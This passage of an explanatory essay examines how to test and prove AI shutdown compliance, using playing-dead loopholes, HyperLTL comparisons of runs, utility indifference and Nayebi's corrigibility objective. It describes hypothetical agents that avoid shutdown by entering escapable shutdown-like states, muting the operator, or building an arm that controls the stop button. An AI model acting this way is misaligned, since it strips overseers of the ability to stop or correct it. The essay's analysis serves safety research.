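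Small errors in the model can also matter. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) represents shutdown as a set of states that the agent can't leave. In its example of "playing dead", an arbitrarily small change to the model creates a state that closely resembles shutdown but has a way out, and the agent enters that state instead. When the paper excludes this behaviour, it gets a reassuring result. If every policy within ε of the best possible score shuts down in fewer than N steps on average, then in any sufficiently similar model, every policy within ε/2 of the best shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps on average.

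Testing can provide some evidence without a model. A harness could copy a run at 300 different points and send a stop order to each copy in a sandbox. This is close to Carey and Everitt's definition of obedience, because the tester decides when to send the order. If all 300 copies stopped and the tests were independent, the company could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1%. The result would apply to real orders only if the agent behaved the same way outside the sandbox.

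### Comparing runs

Checking the requirement to "neither prevent nor provoke the order" means comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened. Clarkson and Schneider introduced hyperproperties for requirements of this kind. An LTL formula classifies single traces as acceptable or unacceptable, whereas a hyperproperty classifies whole systems, treating each system as the set of all its traces. A hyperproperty is therefore a set of sets of traces.

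One of their examples is a limit of one second on the mean response time over all runs. A slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast, so no run can be judged alone. Another is noninterference, which requires that commands from users with access to secrets not affect what other users see. Removing runs can break a hyperproperty. If a program outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit at random, the possible outputs don't depend on the secret, but they do if only the runs that output the secret bit remain.

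Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski (2013), in *A temporal logic of security*, proposed HyperLTL, which extends LTL with variables for whole runs. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) also extends CTL*, a logic that contains both LTL and CTL. In HyperLTL, ∀π means "for every run π", and stop_π means that *stop* holds in that run. For example:

∀π ∀π′ (G(input_π ↔ input_π′) → G(stop_π ↔ stop_π′))

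The formula requires that if two runs have the same inputs at every step, the stop order arrives at the same steps in both. Here, *input* means everything outside the agent's control, and the runs differ in the goal that the company gives the agent. The goal therefore must not affect when the order arrives. This resembles noninterference, with the goal in place of the secret.

A looser version requires the stop order to be equally likely to arrive whatever the agent wants. HyperLTL cannot express probabilities, but a company could compare frequencies across runs. Suppose the order arrives in 20 of 100 runs where stopping would not harm the agent's task, and in 5 of 100 where stopping would ruin it. That difference would give the company a reason to investigate, though it would not be visible in any single log.

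The difference could still be innocent. The agent might have muted the operator in some runs, but it might also have worked more carefully and given her less reason to intervene. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that takes extra care to make a subagent obey stop orders, which reassures its programmers and so makes a shutdown less likely. A vigilant operator also bases her stop orders on what the agent does, which depends on its goal. Requiring stop orders to be equally frequent would therefore penalise good oversight.

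Equal frequencies don't prove that the agent left the button alone, either. Soares and colleagues give an example with "utility indifference", which compensates an agent for the reward it would expect to lose by being shut down. Their agent earns 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected reward from watching the toss is 5. It can also build an arm that presses the stop button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected reward without a shutdown is 10. Utility indifference gives the agent the same value when it is shut down, so it builds the arm.

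A second agent might want tails and build an arm that presses the button on heads. Each agent is shut down half the time, so a stop order is equally likely whatever the agent wants, yet both agents control the button completely. The HyperLTL formula detects this control if the coin is one of the inputs, because the same toss leads to a stop order for one agent and not for the other.

Comparisons of this kind work best when the tester can rerun a situation and change one thing. If the order to stop arrives only when the tester removes the agent's decision to restart a server, the restart prevented it. Carey and Everitt use a causal model to include such interventions in their definitions. Runs in ordinary logs may differ in many ways at once, which can leave the cause unclear.

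Even when we know what caused an event, we may not know whether the agent intended it. An agent might restart the server for maintenance and accidentally take the operator's chat offline, or it might do so to avoid the order. Soares and colleagues forbid *attempts* to manipulate, so their requirement depends on the agent's aim. Carey and Everitt define their conditions through behaviour and its consequences, partly so that testers can check them without access to the agent's internals. The log doesn't contain the agent's aim, just as it doesn't contain the agent's beliefs about a failed check. The goal a company gives its agent may also differ from the one the agent pursues.

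Cullen and colleagues, whose work Thorstad discusses, reward an agent for making every available session length equally likely, so that it has no tendency to keep itself running. This is a requirement on many runs, so no single run can show whether the agent meets it. In one small grid game, the agent can collect more coins by pressing a button that extends the game from two steps to five. The trained agent presses it only half the time. Thorstad objects that there is no limit to how many coins the agent would give up, since it would still press the button only half the time however many coins the longer game offered.

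### Proofs about corrigible agents

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds deference into the agent's objective. In the one-step version, the agent observes part of the situation and sends the human a message. It then acts at once, waits for approval or switches itself off. If it waits, the human replies "on" or "off". The objective is a weighted sum of five scores, with the heaviest weight first:

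1. **Deference:** +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access:** a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything in the message is true, −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** a penalty of up to 1 for changing what the agent could still achieve on a set of other goals.
5. **Task:** the ordinary reward, between −B and B.

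The weights must be far enough apart that gains on lower-priority scores can't make up for a loss on a higher-priority one. If B is 1, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions when the smallest possible impact penalty is 1. The worst result of waiting is 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, and the best result of acting at once is −7 + 4 + 1 = −2. Nayebi proves that every optimal agent waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and keeps its impact to a minimum. Such an agent pursues the task only within those limits.

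This doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In one of Nayebi's examples, the agent meets all the one-step requirements, but the human always replies "on" even though the action is harmful. To prove that the human benefits on average, Nayebi has to assume Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution. Vigilance is demanding in a long task because this agent requests approval for every action, so an operator would have to judge 1,000 requests in a run of 1,000 steps.

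Nayebi also proves a version for many steps, in which subagents inherit the same objective and both the learned scores and the agent's planning may be slightly wrong. The chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact within T steps is at most

ε C (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹)

Here ε measures the errors, C depends on the gaps between the weights, and γ is the discount factor. If there are no errors, the bound is zero for a run of any length. With errors, it soon becomes useless, because at γ = 0.99 the sum in brackets is about 2.3 million after 1,000 steps.

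The proof also needs the gaps between the weights to outweigh all later rewards, which limits γ. Nayebi's appendix puts the limit at one third or less, but it is below 0.1, because raising the fourth weight means raising the three above it, which makes later rewards larger too. An agent with such a γ would value a reward one step later at less than a tenth of the same reward now. Nayebi suggests capping rewards to allow a higher γ, but doesn't derive the resulting bound.

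Somebody might also tamper with the agent after its release, so Nayebi asks whether a program could check an arbitrary agent. Without a time limit, no program can decide for every agent and environment whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Given any computer program, we can build an agent that runs it and misbehaves if and only if the program finishes, so a perfect checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do. The theorem doesn't prevent engineers from proving that a particular harness is safe, and a program can decide whether AG EF stopped holds in any finite model.

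Nayebi argues that checking becomes feasible when the number of steps is fixed. The paper defines an agent as safe if its probability of a violation within those steps is zero. It then proposes running the agent many times, adding noise to the results to protect privacy, and accepting the agent if the estimated frequency of violations is below one quarter. This test doesn't match the definition, because it would usually accept an agent that violates corrigibility in 10% of runs.

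A stricter threshold would help, but sampling can't distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. Even without the added noise, it would take about 3,000 runs without a violation to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. The test also assumes that a program can detect a violation as it occurs. Nayebi's definition requires every subagent to remain corrigible at all future steps, and a run that ends soon after the agent creates a subagent can't show whether that subagent will remain so.
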